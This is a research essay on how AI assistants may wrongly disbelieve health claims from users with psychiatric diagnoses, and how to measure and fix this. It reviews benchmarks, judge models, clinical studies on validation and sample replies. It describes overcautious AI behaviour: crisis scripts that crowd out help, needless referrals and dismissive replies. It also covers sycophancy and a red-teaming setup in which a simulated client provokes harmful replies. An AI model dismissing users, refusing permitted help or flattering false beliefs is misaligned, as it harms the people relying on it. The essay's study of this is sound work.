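A stricter standard for people with a diagnosis isn't unjust if their claims of that kind are less often true. Suppose 1,000 people with a diagnosis each make a claim. The table shows how many mistakes the model would make with the lenient standard it uses for everyone else and with the stricter one.

| True claims out of 1,000 | Mistakes with the lenient standard | Mistakes with the strict standard |
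|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60 true rejected + 120 false accepted = 180 | 180 + 40 = 220 |
| 500 | 50 + 150 = 200 | 150 + 50 = 200 |
| 300 | 30 + 210 = 240 | 90 + 70 = 160 |

If rejecting a true claim does as much harm as accepting a false one, the strict standard is better only when fewer than half the claims are true. If it does three times as much harm, the strict standard is better only when fewer than a quarter are true.

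The test can't measure how many claims are true in real life, because the researchers decide how many true and false messages to write. To find that out, someone would have to record what patients say when they first seek help and later check which claims were true. The proportion would also depend on the kind of claim.

A difference in base rates might also justify only part of a shift. In the example, moving c from −0.38 to +0.38 means requiring evidence about four times as strong. If both mistakes are equally bad, this would be fully justified if two-thirds of claims were true among people without a diagnosis and one-third among people with one. If instead 60% of claims from people with a diagnosis were true, a fair listener would accept about 87% of their true claims and 25% of their false ones. The model accepts only 70% of the true ones, so most of the drop from 90% would be unwarranted.

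Researchers can also tell a model the base rate and measure how much its judgments change. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were written by AI, a difference that should multiply the odds that a given text is AI-written by 16. Models without post-training mostly reacted too little, and most post-trained models reacted too much. If assistants overreact to statistics about diagnoses in the same way, they could treat people unfairly even when the statistics are true.

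A useful variation is to tell the model that 70% of such claims prove correct, whether or not the person has the diagnosis. If the model still gave less weight to claims from people with the diagnosis, a difference in base rates would hardly justify it. Researchers should also run the test without this statement, because instructions can backfire. When Arnold and colleagues told a model to treat the participant's description as irrelevant, it disregarded between 63% and 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description.

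### Instruments that already exist

The categories in *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) sound closest to what is needed. The paper divides harmful replies from an AI counsellor into seven categories, including gaslighting, defined as distorting another person's perception, and invalidation, which includes ignoring or avoiding the person's concerns. A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 5 for severity.

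The gaslighting examples don't establish whether the client is right. In one, rated severity 2, a client says that coworkers have been leaving them out of meetings on purpose, and the counsellor says that exclusion is painful and gently suggests considering other explanations. But "on purpose" is an inference about the coworkers' motives, and the client could be mistaken. The severity 4 example is more convincing because the counsellor casts doubt on something the client has observed. The client reports that their partner reads their messages and is now checking their location, and the counsellor wonders whether noticing these things is part of a pattern in how the client experiences the relationship.

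MHSafeEval does cover the opposite error. Its category for nonfactual statements includes a counsellor who fails to correct a client's claim that overdoses aren't dangerous. But the true and false claims are about different things, so nobody can use them to calculate a sensitivity or a criterion.

Its failure rates also don't measure how often assistants gaslight ordinary users, because a second model plays the client and tries to provoke harmful replies, revising its approach up to five times. It succeeded in at least 91% of attempts against each of the eight models tested. A reply counts as a failure at severity 2 or above, and the judge's instructions label severity 2 "Minimal Concern".

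*RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 29 yes-or-no questions, developed with clinicians, to assess replies to people who care for relatives with dementia. Seven of the questions fall under "epistemic arrogance", which here mostly means overconfidence: excessive certainty about a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, sweeping generalisations, missing caveats, and failing to mention the limits of AI or defer to professionals. None covers whether the reply treats the user's account as credible. If a user reported pain, the reply "This may be your anxiety, but I'm only an AI, so please check with your doctor" could pass all seven and still discount everything the user said about it.

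Five other questions cover "uncritical affirmation", such as agreeing with a carer who thinks asking for help means failure. RubRIX is therefore better at detecting too much agreement with users than too little belief in what they say, although its questions about inattention might catch a reply that ignores a danger.

Goel also led the audit in which some models blamed distress on being an immigrant, a problem RubRIX can miss. Goel and colleagues found that, with one small exception, the share of replies with any RubRIX risk differed by at most 2.4 percentage points between marginalised and majority identities.

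A RubRIX score is the share of the 29 questions on which a reply fails, so a reply with one fault scores about 0.03, whether it left out a "might" or overlooked a suicide threat. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026), which uses RubRIX, warns that the scores measure how common the risks are, not how serious they are.

A third design, from research on spiritual and scientific testimony, addresses how much trust a speaker has earned. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) invented a village where two people forecast the river level each week. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each then endorsed explanations of local events, for example that a summer fever came from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Models rated each explanation from 0 to 100, and Guan measured how many points higher they rated it when the better forecaster endorsed it.

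Five of the six models gave the better forecaster an advantage of 18 to 30 points on natural explanations but less than 6 on spiritual ones. Part of this gap could be a floor effect, since the models already rated spiritual explanations near zero. When Guan told the models that spirits exist in the village, those ratings rose, and the gap remained in four of the five models but disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B.

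Another result is more relevant to psychiatric patients. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit for the forecasts, every model gave them less of an advantage on natural explanations, although their record was unchanged. Similarly, a listener who hears one strange belief from a patient may then doubt everything else the patient reports.

The design would be easy to adapt. A test could describe two users, one with schizophrenia and one without, who each have 20 past symptom reports, 18 of them confirmed by tests. If a model gave less weight to the next report from the user with schizophrenia, the users' records could not justify the difference. But Guan collected only numerical ratings about third parties. An assistant might rate a user as highly reliable and still recommend breathing exercises, so an adapted test would also have to score the advice.

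### Checking the judges

Thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so researchers usually rely on a judge model. Lee and colleagues compared theirs with two human experts on 100 conversations, and it agreed with them 87% and 80% of the time. But the judge and the experts called most of the replies harmful, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.33 and 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

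When Lee and colleagues had a different model rejudge the replies, the two judges agreed on whether a reply was harmful between 41% and 62% of the time, depending on the model that wrote it. For most of the models, that was no better than a coin toss. The human experts disagreed most about three kinds of reply, including the gentle gaslighting in the example about meetings. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that even trained clinicians can overlook such harm, but it could equally mean that the clinicians were right and the definition is too broad.

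Researchers on the RubRIX project reviewed its judge's verdicts and agreed with about 90% of them. However, they assessed whether each verdict was appropriate instead of scoring the replies without seeing the verdicts. It is easier to approve a reasonable-looking verdict than to reach the same one independently.

Rare faults are also hard to audit with a small sample. In the identity audit, Goel and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts, 25 on replies it had flagged for blaming an identity and 25 on replies it hadn't. They disagreed with one verdict, which was on a flagged reply. This is good evidence that the flags were right, but weaker evidence that the judge caught everything. Finding no faults in 25 unflagged replies is compatible with up to about 11% of unflagged replies having the fault, while the judge flagged only about 2% of the replies to marginalised writers in the main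 set of suicidal posts. Ruling out a rate above 1% would require checking about 300 unflagged replies.

A judge could also be prejudiced. Suppose an assistant dismisses 20% of claims from everyone. If the judge catches 90% of the dismissals when the user has no diagnosis but only 60% when the user has schizophrenia, it will report rates of 18% and 12%. The assistant would then seem to dismiss people with schizophrenia less often. To reduce this risk, researchers can remove the diagnosis from the message and the reply before judging whether the reply accepts the claim. The judge still needs to know what the user claimed, so researchers can't show it only the reply, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did. Human checkers should also review replies to each group separately.

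Patients and clinicians should both label some of the replies, because they know different things. Someone with lupus may recognise a polite phrase that doctors have used to dismiss them, while an emergency doctor knows whether "see someone this week" is safe advice for a new chest pain. Combining their labels into one score would hide cases where a reply sounds respectful to patients but worries doctors, or the reverse. Clinicians helped check MHSafeEval and RubRIX, but neither paper mentions patients or carers among the checkers.

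### Longer conversations

A single reply can't show whether an assistant corrects itself. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, restricting the simulated client to one message cut its success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 98% to 16%. But a client that adapts to each reply produces a different conversation every time, so researchers can't fairly compare users with and without a diagnosis.

Researchers can give every model the same opening by writing the user's first message and a dismissive reply themselves, then having each model continue from the user's objection. They can vary whether the user has a diagnosis and whether the objection gives evidence or only expresses doubt. An objection with evidence should change the advice more than one that only expresses doubt. In some conversations, the first reply should be correct and the user mistaken, or the test would reward models that always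 give in.

Longer tests can also show whether a model gives more credence to people who have been truthful before. Arnold and colleagues repeated their urn game for twelve rounds, scored each model's ratings for accuracy, and revealed after every round whether the participant had told the truth. One model began by disregarding most participants, but its average rating rose from 0.51 to 0.76 as evidence accumulated. By the last rounds, four of the five models rated Black and white participants with identical records within 0.02 of each other. An assistant rarely learns whether a user was right, but sometimes the user returns and says, for example, that a blood test confirmed the problem. A test could include such a message and measure whether the assistant gives the user's next report more weight.

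### Before and after safety training

Even an accurate measurement of a credibility deficit wouldn't show that safety training caused it. The model may have learned it earlier from medical writing, or a system prompt may be causing it.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting crises in mental health conversations, but its advice was less safe. In a scenario about panic attacks, the score for safe advice fell from 9.68 to 7.64 out of 10. Safety training might explain both changes, but the two models also differ in many other ways, so comparing old and new products can't show whether it does.

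*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) attributes a similar problem to safety training. Models had to guide users through a therapy exercise, and some did worse when the user mentioned self-harm. One added a safety check at the end, and another left out part of the exercise or returned nothing. Two others, Qwen 3.5 122B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, performed almost equally well with and without the mention of self-harm. The paper suggests that safety training interferes only in certain model families. That may be right, but the evidence comes from finished models, so it can't separate the effect of safety training from the effects of other differences between them.

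The direct test is to give the same messages to the same model before and after post-training. Laubrock did this for authorship, using models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of post-training. On average, post-training reduced d′ by 0.34. Most of the change came when the models learned to imitate example conversations, and the later training on preferences usually added little. But post-training also made several models much better at judging whether statements containing "not" were true.

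An untrained model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Laubrock therefore gave the trained and untrained versions the same plain text and excluded cases in which a model seldom gave either permitted answer. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes an alternative for longer replies, in which researchers write the beginning of the reply and both versions continue it.

Post-training teaches models many things besides safety, such as how to follow instructions. To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same ordinary conversations. One copy would also learn from examples of cautious replies to distressed users, another from the same number of unrelated examples, and the third from nothing extra. Laubrock ran a similar experiment with about 2,000 added judgements about who had written news articles. Correct examples improved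 the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages, but made it rank chat messages the wrong way round. Examples about suicide could likewise have unexpected effects on replies about chest pain.

The test is whether safety training changes the gap in c between users with a diagnosis and users without one. Suppose c is 0.10 higher for users with a diagnosis before training and 0.76 higher afterwards. If the copy trained on unrelated examples shows no such change, safety training caused the extra 0.66. If c instead rises by the same amount for everyone, the training has made the model more sceptical in general, which may be a fault but isn't prejudice against people with a diagnosis. If c falls and the model accepts more false claims, the training has pushed it towards believing too much.

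Outsiders can run this experiment only on models that developers have published, and the ones Laubrock used were small. Only the companies have copies of the leading commercial assistants from before and after safety training. The companies could also switch their system prompts and classifiers on and off one at a time, which would show whether a dismissive reply comes from the model or from something added to it.

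## Ways of replying that take the user's word seriously and still protect them

Clinicians and psychologists have studied how to respond to people without discounting what they report, and their work suggests several designs for an assistant's replies. Researchers have tried hardly any of these on language models, so each is still a hypothesis about what would help.

### Doubt in an emergency department

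In *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation*, Bergen, Bortolotti and colleagues studied how clinicians express doubt, using video recordings of psychiatric assessments in an English emergency department. They chose five of the 46 recordings to analyse closely. In three, the practitioner rejected the patient's account of their self-harm or suicidal thoughts and substituted another, while in two the practitioner accepted it.

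The practitioners who doubted patients rarely said so. They used techniques that earlier researchers had found in police interviews and courtrooms, such as questions that imply a contradiction ("Didn't you tell your GP that you were coping okay?"). Other questions implied that anyone who calls a helpline can't really want to die.

Bortolotti (2025), in *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine*, discusses two of these patients. Robert, a student, said he was miserable and suicidal. The practitioner pointed out that he sometimes smiled, so there must be times when he wasn't miserable. When Robert agreed that he wouldn't have ended his life that night, the practitioner suggested there had been a miscommunication about his being suicidal. Robert said, "No I am." He left with advice to visit a self-help website and continue with university counselling.

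Gemma had obsessive-compulsive disorder and felt that it forbade her to eat more than 800 calories a day. She said she was unable to eat, and the practitioner talked as if she could choose to. She wanted specialist help, but the practitioner suggested that someone sit with her at mealtimes. Three months later, she had lost much more weight and qualified for a diagnosis of anorexia. Robert had been back to the emergency department twice, once after an overdose.

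Bortolotti accepts that a better conversation might not have prevented either outcome. The researchers also picked the clearest examples they could find, so the study can't show how common such doubt is, and they didn't interview the practitioners about their reasons. But the study does show in detail how a listener can discount someone while letting them talk. The practitioner believed what Robert said about that night, which suited the view that he wasn't in danger, but didn't believe him when he said he was suicidal. An assistant does something similar if it accepts "I've had panic disorder for six years" and ignores "this is different".

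Practitioners also told Bergen and colleagues that a patient who senses doubt describes their symptoms more strongly in order to be taken seriously, which makes the practitioner even more sceptical. If a user's second message to an assistant is more dramatic than the first, the assistant's first reply may be the reason.

Bortolotti proposes that listeners explore a report before challenging it, unless they already have evidence that the speaker is unreliable. They should need especially strong grounds to challenge what speakers say about their own feelings. This is also her answer to Kious and colleagues, who feared that epistemic justice would oblige psychiatrists to believe everything patients say. A practitioner may still disagree with Robert after hearing him out.

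She gives two practical reasons for this rule. A practitioner who challenges too early may miss information and choose the wrong treatment, and a patient who feels unheard may not come back. *‘Relieved to be seen’* (Quinlivan, Gorman and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 88 patients and 14 carers about hospital assessments after self-harm, gives some support to the second reason. People felt less suicidal after compassionate assessments, but some assessments did harm. The rule needs an exception for emergencies, though, because someone with heavy pressure in their chest needs an ambulance first.

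### Experiments on validation

Several experiments have tested whether validating replies make people feel better. In *The effect of validating and invalidating communication on satisfaction, pain and affect*, Vangronsveld and Linton (2012) randomly assigned 28 nurses with back pain to a validating or an invalidating interview. The validated nurses were more satisfied and reported less pain afterwards. Their frustration fell, while the other group's rose. Because there was no neutral group for comparison, the study couldn't show whether validation had helped or invalidation had hurt.

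Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues (2016), in *The power of invalidating communication*, added a third group that got no reply. They gave 90 healthy volunteers arithmetic problems that were impossible to finish in the time allowed. A researcher then asked two-thirds of them how they felt and gave either validating replies ("lots of people have said that they felt that way") or invalidating ones ("you shouldn't be as stressed"). The rest typed their feelings into an online form.

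| | Validating reply | No reply | Invalidating reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understood and accepted (1 to 5) | 4.75 | 4.18 | 2.26 |
| Felt safe (1 to 4) | 3.83 | 3.77 | 3.27 |
| Would not take part again | 1 person | 1 person | 8 people |

In an experiment by Greville-Harris and colleagues, invalidating replies lowered the feeling of safety by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with no reply, a large effect. Validating replies made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that avoiding invalidation may matter more than adding validation. But the people who got no reply also had no conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that a neutral reply would be as good as a validating one. Edmond (2015) did include neutral replies in *The Influence of Validation of Pain-Related Thoughts and Feelings*, but the reported benefit of validation to mood is relative to invalidating replies.

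Copying phrases from these experiments into an assistant would be a mistake. "Lots of people have felt that way" is comforting to someone struggling with hard sums, but it would be dismissive to someone with new chest pain. Greville-Harris and colleagues note that even well-meant reassurance can leave patients feeling that nobody listened. In *Interpretations of partners' responses to pain behaviours*, a few people with chronic pain took an offer of help as a sign that their partner doubted what they could do.

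The effect may also depend on the emotion. In *The who and what of validation*, Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) had 126 students imagine being rejected by their mother or embarrassing themselves at a job interview. A computer then told them that either 90% or only 10% of other people had reported the same main emotion. Among students who had more trouble managing their emotions, validating shame or sadness improved their mood more, while validating fear improved it less. Kuo and colleagues ran six main analyses without correcting for the number of tests, so this result needs repeating. The percentages were also scripted, and an assistant couldn't honestly make up such figures.

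*Effects of (in)validation and plain versus technical language* (2020) reports the experiment most like a chat with software. In it, 132 pain-free people received painful heat while an avatar validated or invalidated what they said about it. They noticed the difference in the avatar's replies, but it didn't change how much pain they reported.

Validation may help people remember advice. Lee, Birkinshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Autobiographical memory of validating and invalidating consultations is associated with recall capacity*, asked 245 adults with chronic pain to write about a consultation in which a clinician had validated or invalidated their pain. Everyone then heard 20 short health tips. Those who had described a validating consultation later remembered 5.67 tips on average, compared with 5.05 in the other group, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The groups did not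 differ clearly in pain or fear afterwards, so a drop in fear doesn't seem to explain the result. The study excluded people who reported mental health conditions, and the tips came from a recording, not from the clinician participants had written about. If the effect carries over to chats with AI assistants, a user who feels dismissed might be less likely to remember the warning signs listed at the end of a reply.

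None of these experiments tested whether validation leads to safer decisions. They give developers better grounds for removing invalidating phrases than for adding sympathetic ones.

### Discussing delusions

*Miscommunication in Doctor–Patient Communication* (2018) describes psychiatrists who avoided the subject when patients tried to discuss their psychotic symptoms, and a training programme meant to change this. The programme was based on the idea that avoidance leaves patients feeling poorly understood and weakens a relationship that might help them. An assistant that answers every strange belief with only a helpline number is also avoiding the subject.

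In *Spiritually significant hallucinations* (2024), Cullinan, Woods and colleagues suggest asking patients who hear voices with a religious meaning whether the voices are distressing or welcome, how they affect daily life, and how the patient's beliefs have developed. A clinician can also ask whether the beliefs changed recently and whether the patient's religious community shares them. They keep diagnosis separate from the question of what the experience means to the patient. They refuse to provide a checklist for telling illness from religious experience, because a clinician who is filling one in may stop listening.

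One of their invented patients, a young Muslim man, hears voices that he believes are jinns (spirits) telling him to kill his father. A clinician who dismissed the jinns at once might never hear about the command, while one who treated them as purely religious might leave a dangerous situation to the imam. Asking what the voices say and whether he can resist them protects both the man and his father.

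Joanna Barber, who co-wrote the article, writes from experience as a patient. She says that explaining such experiences away as illness can be painful and alienating, but that the idea of illness can also relieve people who blame themselves for not praying hard enough. The method is based on experience like hers and on clinical practice, and Cullinan and colleagues give no data on whether it improves outcomes.

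An assistant could borrow the questions, but some would be risky in a long chat. "Why do you think they chose you?" invites a user with a persecutory delusion to add to the theory, and the assistant's interest may look like agreement. Questions about sleep, safety, what the user saw and when it began are less likely to do this. Psychiatric teams can also bring in a chaplain or, with the patient's consent, speak to relatives. An assistant can't do either, but it can encourage the user to talk to someone they already trust.

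### Six designs for assistants

The first way to reply is to accept the user's experience while leaving its cause open. "You feel a heavy pressure" takes the user's word about what they feel, which they know best, without attributing it to panic or heart disease. *Defining pain-validation* (Nicola, Correia and colleagues, 2022) likewise makes belief in the person's pain the first requirement for validating it. However, this approach can make an assistant evasive. Someone who describes the same panic attack that doctors have already investigated deserves to hear that it is probably panic.

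An assistant that asks questions before drawing conclusions protects users from explanations that nothing in their account supports. But Robert's assessment shows how easily a question can express disbelief, so the assistant should ask only questions whose answers could change its advice. Answering also takes time and effort, and a user who is exhausted or in pain may give up after the third question.

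An assistant could also first judge how urgent the symptoms would be in someone with no psychiatric history, then lower the urgency only if the diagnosis gave a specific reason to. This protects people like Elyn Saks, whose schizophrenia diagnosis had no evident bearing on her headache. The assistant can't ignore the diagnosis, because some diagnoses should raise the urgency. Vomiting, for example, is more dangerous for someone who takes lithium.

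When a diagnosis does make harmless episodes more common, this design can have serious drawbacks. Suppose someone with panic disorder has 50 episodes of chest pain, one of them dangerous. They say "this is different" in 60% of dangerous episodes and 20% of harmless ones, the same invented rates as before.

| Rule for going to hospital | Unnecessary trips | Chance of catching the dangerous episode |
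|---|---|---|
| Never, because it's probably panic | 0 | 0% |
| When the user says it feels different | About 10 | 60% |
| Every time, ignoring the diagnosis | 49 | 100% |

Taking the user's word leads to a fifth as many unnecessary trips, but it misses two in five dangerous episodes. A sensible assistant would therefore also recommend urgent care for chest pressure that comes on with exertion, even if the user says it feels like their usual panic.

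In a fourth design, the assistant states any concern openly, as its own view, and gives its reason. If an assistant suspects panic and switches to breathing exercises without saying why, the user can't correct it. If it writes, "I wonder whether this is panic, because it came on suddenly in a crowd," the user can answer that it came on at home. However, some users will feel insulted or frightened by such openness, and someone with a persecutory delusion may decide that the assistant is part of the plot.

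An assistant can offer crisis help and also answer the user's question, so that the safety message isn't its only response. *Experiences of care for self-harm in the emergency department* reports that formulaic risk assessments, which practitioners used partly because they feared blame, got in the way of helping patients. A crisis script can also get in the way of helping a user who feels hopeless and has asked how to tell their employer they are ill. The assistant can give the crisis number, ask whether the user is safe and help them work out what to tell their employer. It should not answer a question if the answer could help someone hurt themselves, such as what dose is fatal.

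The last design is to revise when corrected, which requires a rule about what counts as a correction. The assistant should immediately accept corrections about the user's own experience ("I said pressure, not stabbing"). It should reconsider its view of a cause when the user gives new evidence, but if the user only repeats a theory, it should explain its reasoning again and keep its view. Without such a rule, the assistant will end up agreeing with users who keep arguing. It also has to change its advice when the correction warrants it. When Robert insisted that he was suicidal, the practitioner replied "You are" but still offered a website and counselling.

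Researchers have tested parts of these designs in models, but mostly while studying something else:

| Design | Nearest evidence from models |
|---|---|
| Accept the experience, leave the cause open | Aquilina and colleagues linked failures to protect delusional users with accepting their premises, not with emotional validation |
| Ask before inferring | No test that isolates it |
| Judge urgency from symptoms first | No direct test, though Wong's headache audit shows how a likely diagnosis can lower urgency |
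| State a concern openly | Anthropic instructs Claude to do this but has published no comparison with and without the instruction |
| Offer crisis help alongside an answer | Rein and colleagues scored replies for both, but did not compare them with crisis help alone |
| Revise when corrected | Manoranjan and colleagues found that models often revise a diagnosis without new evidence |

Goel and colleagues' clinician-written instructions reduced unsupported attributions, but they forbade the practical help that the fifth design would keep.

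### Three replies, rewritten

The first message below is the one about chest pain after carrying shopping upstairs, and the other two are also invented.

| Message | A poor reply | A better reply |
|---|---|---|
| A user with panic disorder has a new, heavy pressure in the chest after climbing stairs. They say it isn't like their panic attacks and plan to lie down. | "That sounds frightening. With your history, it's most likely anxiety. Try breathing in for four counts, and see a doctor if you're still worried." | "Please call an ambulance now instead of lying down. Heavy chest pressure that starts on the stairs can be a heart problem, and I'd tell anyone the same. You know your panic attacks, and you say this is different. It may turn out to be harmless, but someone needs to check." |
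| "My doctor says I need more exercise. I have ME/CFS, and every time I walk for 20 minutes, I spend the next three days in bed." | "It's hard to get moving when you're tired! Start with ten minutes a day and build up. Exercise will give you more energy." | "If 20 minutes costs you three days in bed, I wouldn't push on with the walks. Getting worse after exertion is typical of ME/CFS. Does your doctor know about the days in bed? A short diary could help you show them. If you notice something new, such as chest pain or fainting, get it checked and don't assume it's ME/CFS." |
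| "My neighbours are monitoring me. They've put a camera over their door, and they come out whenever I do. I've hardly slept for four nights." | "Nobody is monitoring you. These thoughts can be a symptom of psychosis. Please contact a mental health professional." | "Four nights with hardly any sleep must be exhausting. I don't think the camera and the timing show that they're monitoring you, because many people have door cameras and neighbours often go out at similar times. I only know what you've told me, though. Did this start before or after you stopped sleeping? Do you feel safe tonight, and have you thought about confronting them? Whatever they're doing, I'd see a doctor today about the sleep." |

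In the chest-pain case, the better reply gives the urgent advice first and includes no questions, because no answer would make it safe to wait. It then uses the user's comparison of the two kinds of pain as a second reason to seek urgent care. The advice doesn't depend on the comparison, so a user who couldn't tell them apart would get the same protection.

The user with ME/CFS has direct knowledge of what happened after each walk. "Every time" may be an exaggeration, because people remember bad days better than uneventful ones, and a diary can check this without suggesting that the user is making it up. The assistant also hasn't heard the doctor's side. The doctor may have had a good reason for recommending exercise, or may not know about the days in bed, so the reply sends the user back to the doctor with better information. Its last sentence guards against diagnostic overshadowing by ME/CFS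 itself.

The case of the neighbours is the hardest because both errors are easy to make. In the table's poor reply, the assistant contradicts the user without asking anything. It would be equally bad to reply, "Trust your instincts, and write down every time they leave the house," which gives a frightened person a reason to watch the neighbours all day. In the better reply, the assistant accepts that there is a camera and that the user isn't sleeping, disagrees about what the camera shows, and gives a reason that the user can examine. The advice to see a doctor is sound whether or not the user is right about the neighbours. Someone whose neighbours are spying on them would still find this reply too sceptical. If they answered that the neighbours had repeated a private phone call back to them word for word, the assistant should take the possibility of spying much more seriously.

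### When caution feeds the fear

People with health anxiety are a hard case for all these designs. They may check a symptom, feel relieved for a while, then start to doubt and check again. A cautious reply gives them something new to check, while a reassuring one may help only until the doubt returns.

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that overly cautious health advice is itself dangerous because it can lead people with anxiety or OCD to avoid foods, have unnecessary tests or wash until their skin is damaged. They cite research in which over half the users of a symptom-checking app had clinically relevant health anxiety. In another study they cite, people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt better.

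Researchers tested three chatbots through their ordinary websites in August 2025, using 21 questions based on the worries of two of the team, who have or had OCD. One of those two labelled the replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 11 of its 21 replies, GPT-5 in four, and a Qwen model in none.

In one question, the user said doctors had checked their chest pain more than 20 times, found it harmless, and advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini replied that it wasn't a medical professional and that the user should see a provider if worried. This ignored the most useful information in the message, the doctors' findings and advice. GPT-5 replied that the risk of an emergency was low and advised against going to the emergency room. It suggested ways to manage the anxiety and added that new or severe symptoms would be different.

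These results are only a demonstration. The sample is tiny, no clinician judged which visits were unnecessary, and a second person who labelled ten of the replies agreed only moderately with the first (average kappa 0.53). The models are also old now. Guo and colleagues did not test whether models told people to stay at home when they needed a visit, so a model that told everyone to stay at home would have done very well on unnecessary visits.

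Part of Guo and colleagues' proposal also conflicts with asking before inferring. They want models to recognise likely anxiety from a user's wording, and they gave credit for it. In one of their questions, someone asks about rabies after a dog passed very close to them, because they aren't sure whether it touched them. Guo and colleagues call this uncertainty a classic symptom of OCD. But plenty of people without OCD could write the same question, so the wording alone doesn't justify suggesting a disorder. The assistant doesn't need to suggest one, because the risk of rabies is close to zero whether or not the person is anxious. It can say so once, give the reason and leave out the list of symptoms to watch for.

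The user with 20 checks does give evidence of a pattern, and the assistant can use it. Those checks are strong evidence about the pain the doctors examined, but much weaker evidence about a new pressure that starts on the stairs. The assistant therefore needs to know whether anything has changed. An anxious user may say "this is different" often, so a specific question, such as whether the pain now comes on with exertion, is more informative than a general one. If nothing has changed, it could reply:

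"Your doctors have checked this pain more than 20 times and advised against more checking. You say it's the same pain, so I wouldn't go in tonight. I'd rather not go through the possible causes again, because that's another kind of checking. Did your doctors tell you which changes should bring you back? I can also help you get through the next hour without looking anything up."

This reply relies on the user's account of what the doctors said, which could be wrong. But the patients in *Why Reassurance Fails in Patients with Unexplained Symptoms* tended to remember what they were told as more worrying than it was, so a report that the doctors found nothing deserves more trust than an alarming one.

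Guo and colleagues consider the objection that over-caution does less harm overall because a missed emergency is so serious. They answer that helping anxious users doesn't require accepting more missed emergencies if models get better at telling anxiety from an emergency. That is true if the model improves, but with a given model, fewer false alarms will usually mean more missed emergencies, and developers have to choose how many of each to accept.

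### Validation and sycophancy

Critics of validating replies can object that validation slides into sycophancy. An assistant that says "It makes sense that you're frightened" acknowledges a feeling, but if it adds "with your neighbours watching you", it also accepts the user's belief about the neighbours. The longer sentence sounds more natural and sympathetic, so people scoring replies may well prefer it. Over a long chat, small concessions like this could add up to full agreement. Training can also cause this slide unintentionally. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained only to sound warmer became less accurate.

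Validating what a user says doesn't logically require agreeing with it. Bortolotti asks the listener to engage with what a person says but allows the listener to reach a different conclusion. Aquilina and colleagues' results fit this, but they are correlations across simulated conversations, and a model can still fail to separate validation from agreement.

The experiments on people suggest that most of the benefit of validation may come from avoiding invalidation. If so, an assistant doesn't need to praise the user's instincts or repeat how understandable everything is. It can mention the particular things the user reported and then give advice. This leaves less room for flattery, although some lonely or ashamed users may want more warmth.

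Disagreement can also show that someone has listened. In the reply about the neighbours, the assistant mentions the camera and the timing and explains why they don't persuade it. A sycophantic reply could agree without mentioning either.

Developers could test whether the objection holds for their own model by sending it matched true and false claims, with and without an instruction to validate feelings. If the instruction makes the model accept more of the false claims but no more of the true ones, validation has turned into sycophancy. Ideally, the model's judgements about causes would stay the same while more of its replies used what the user reported feeling.
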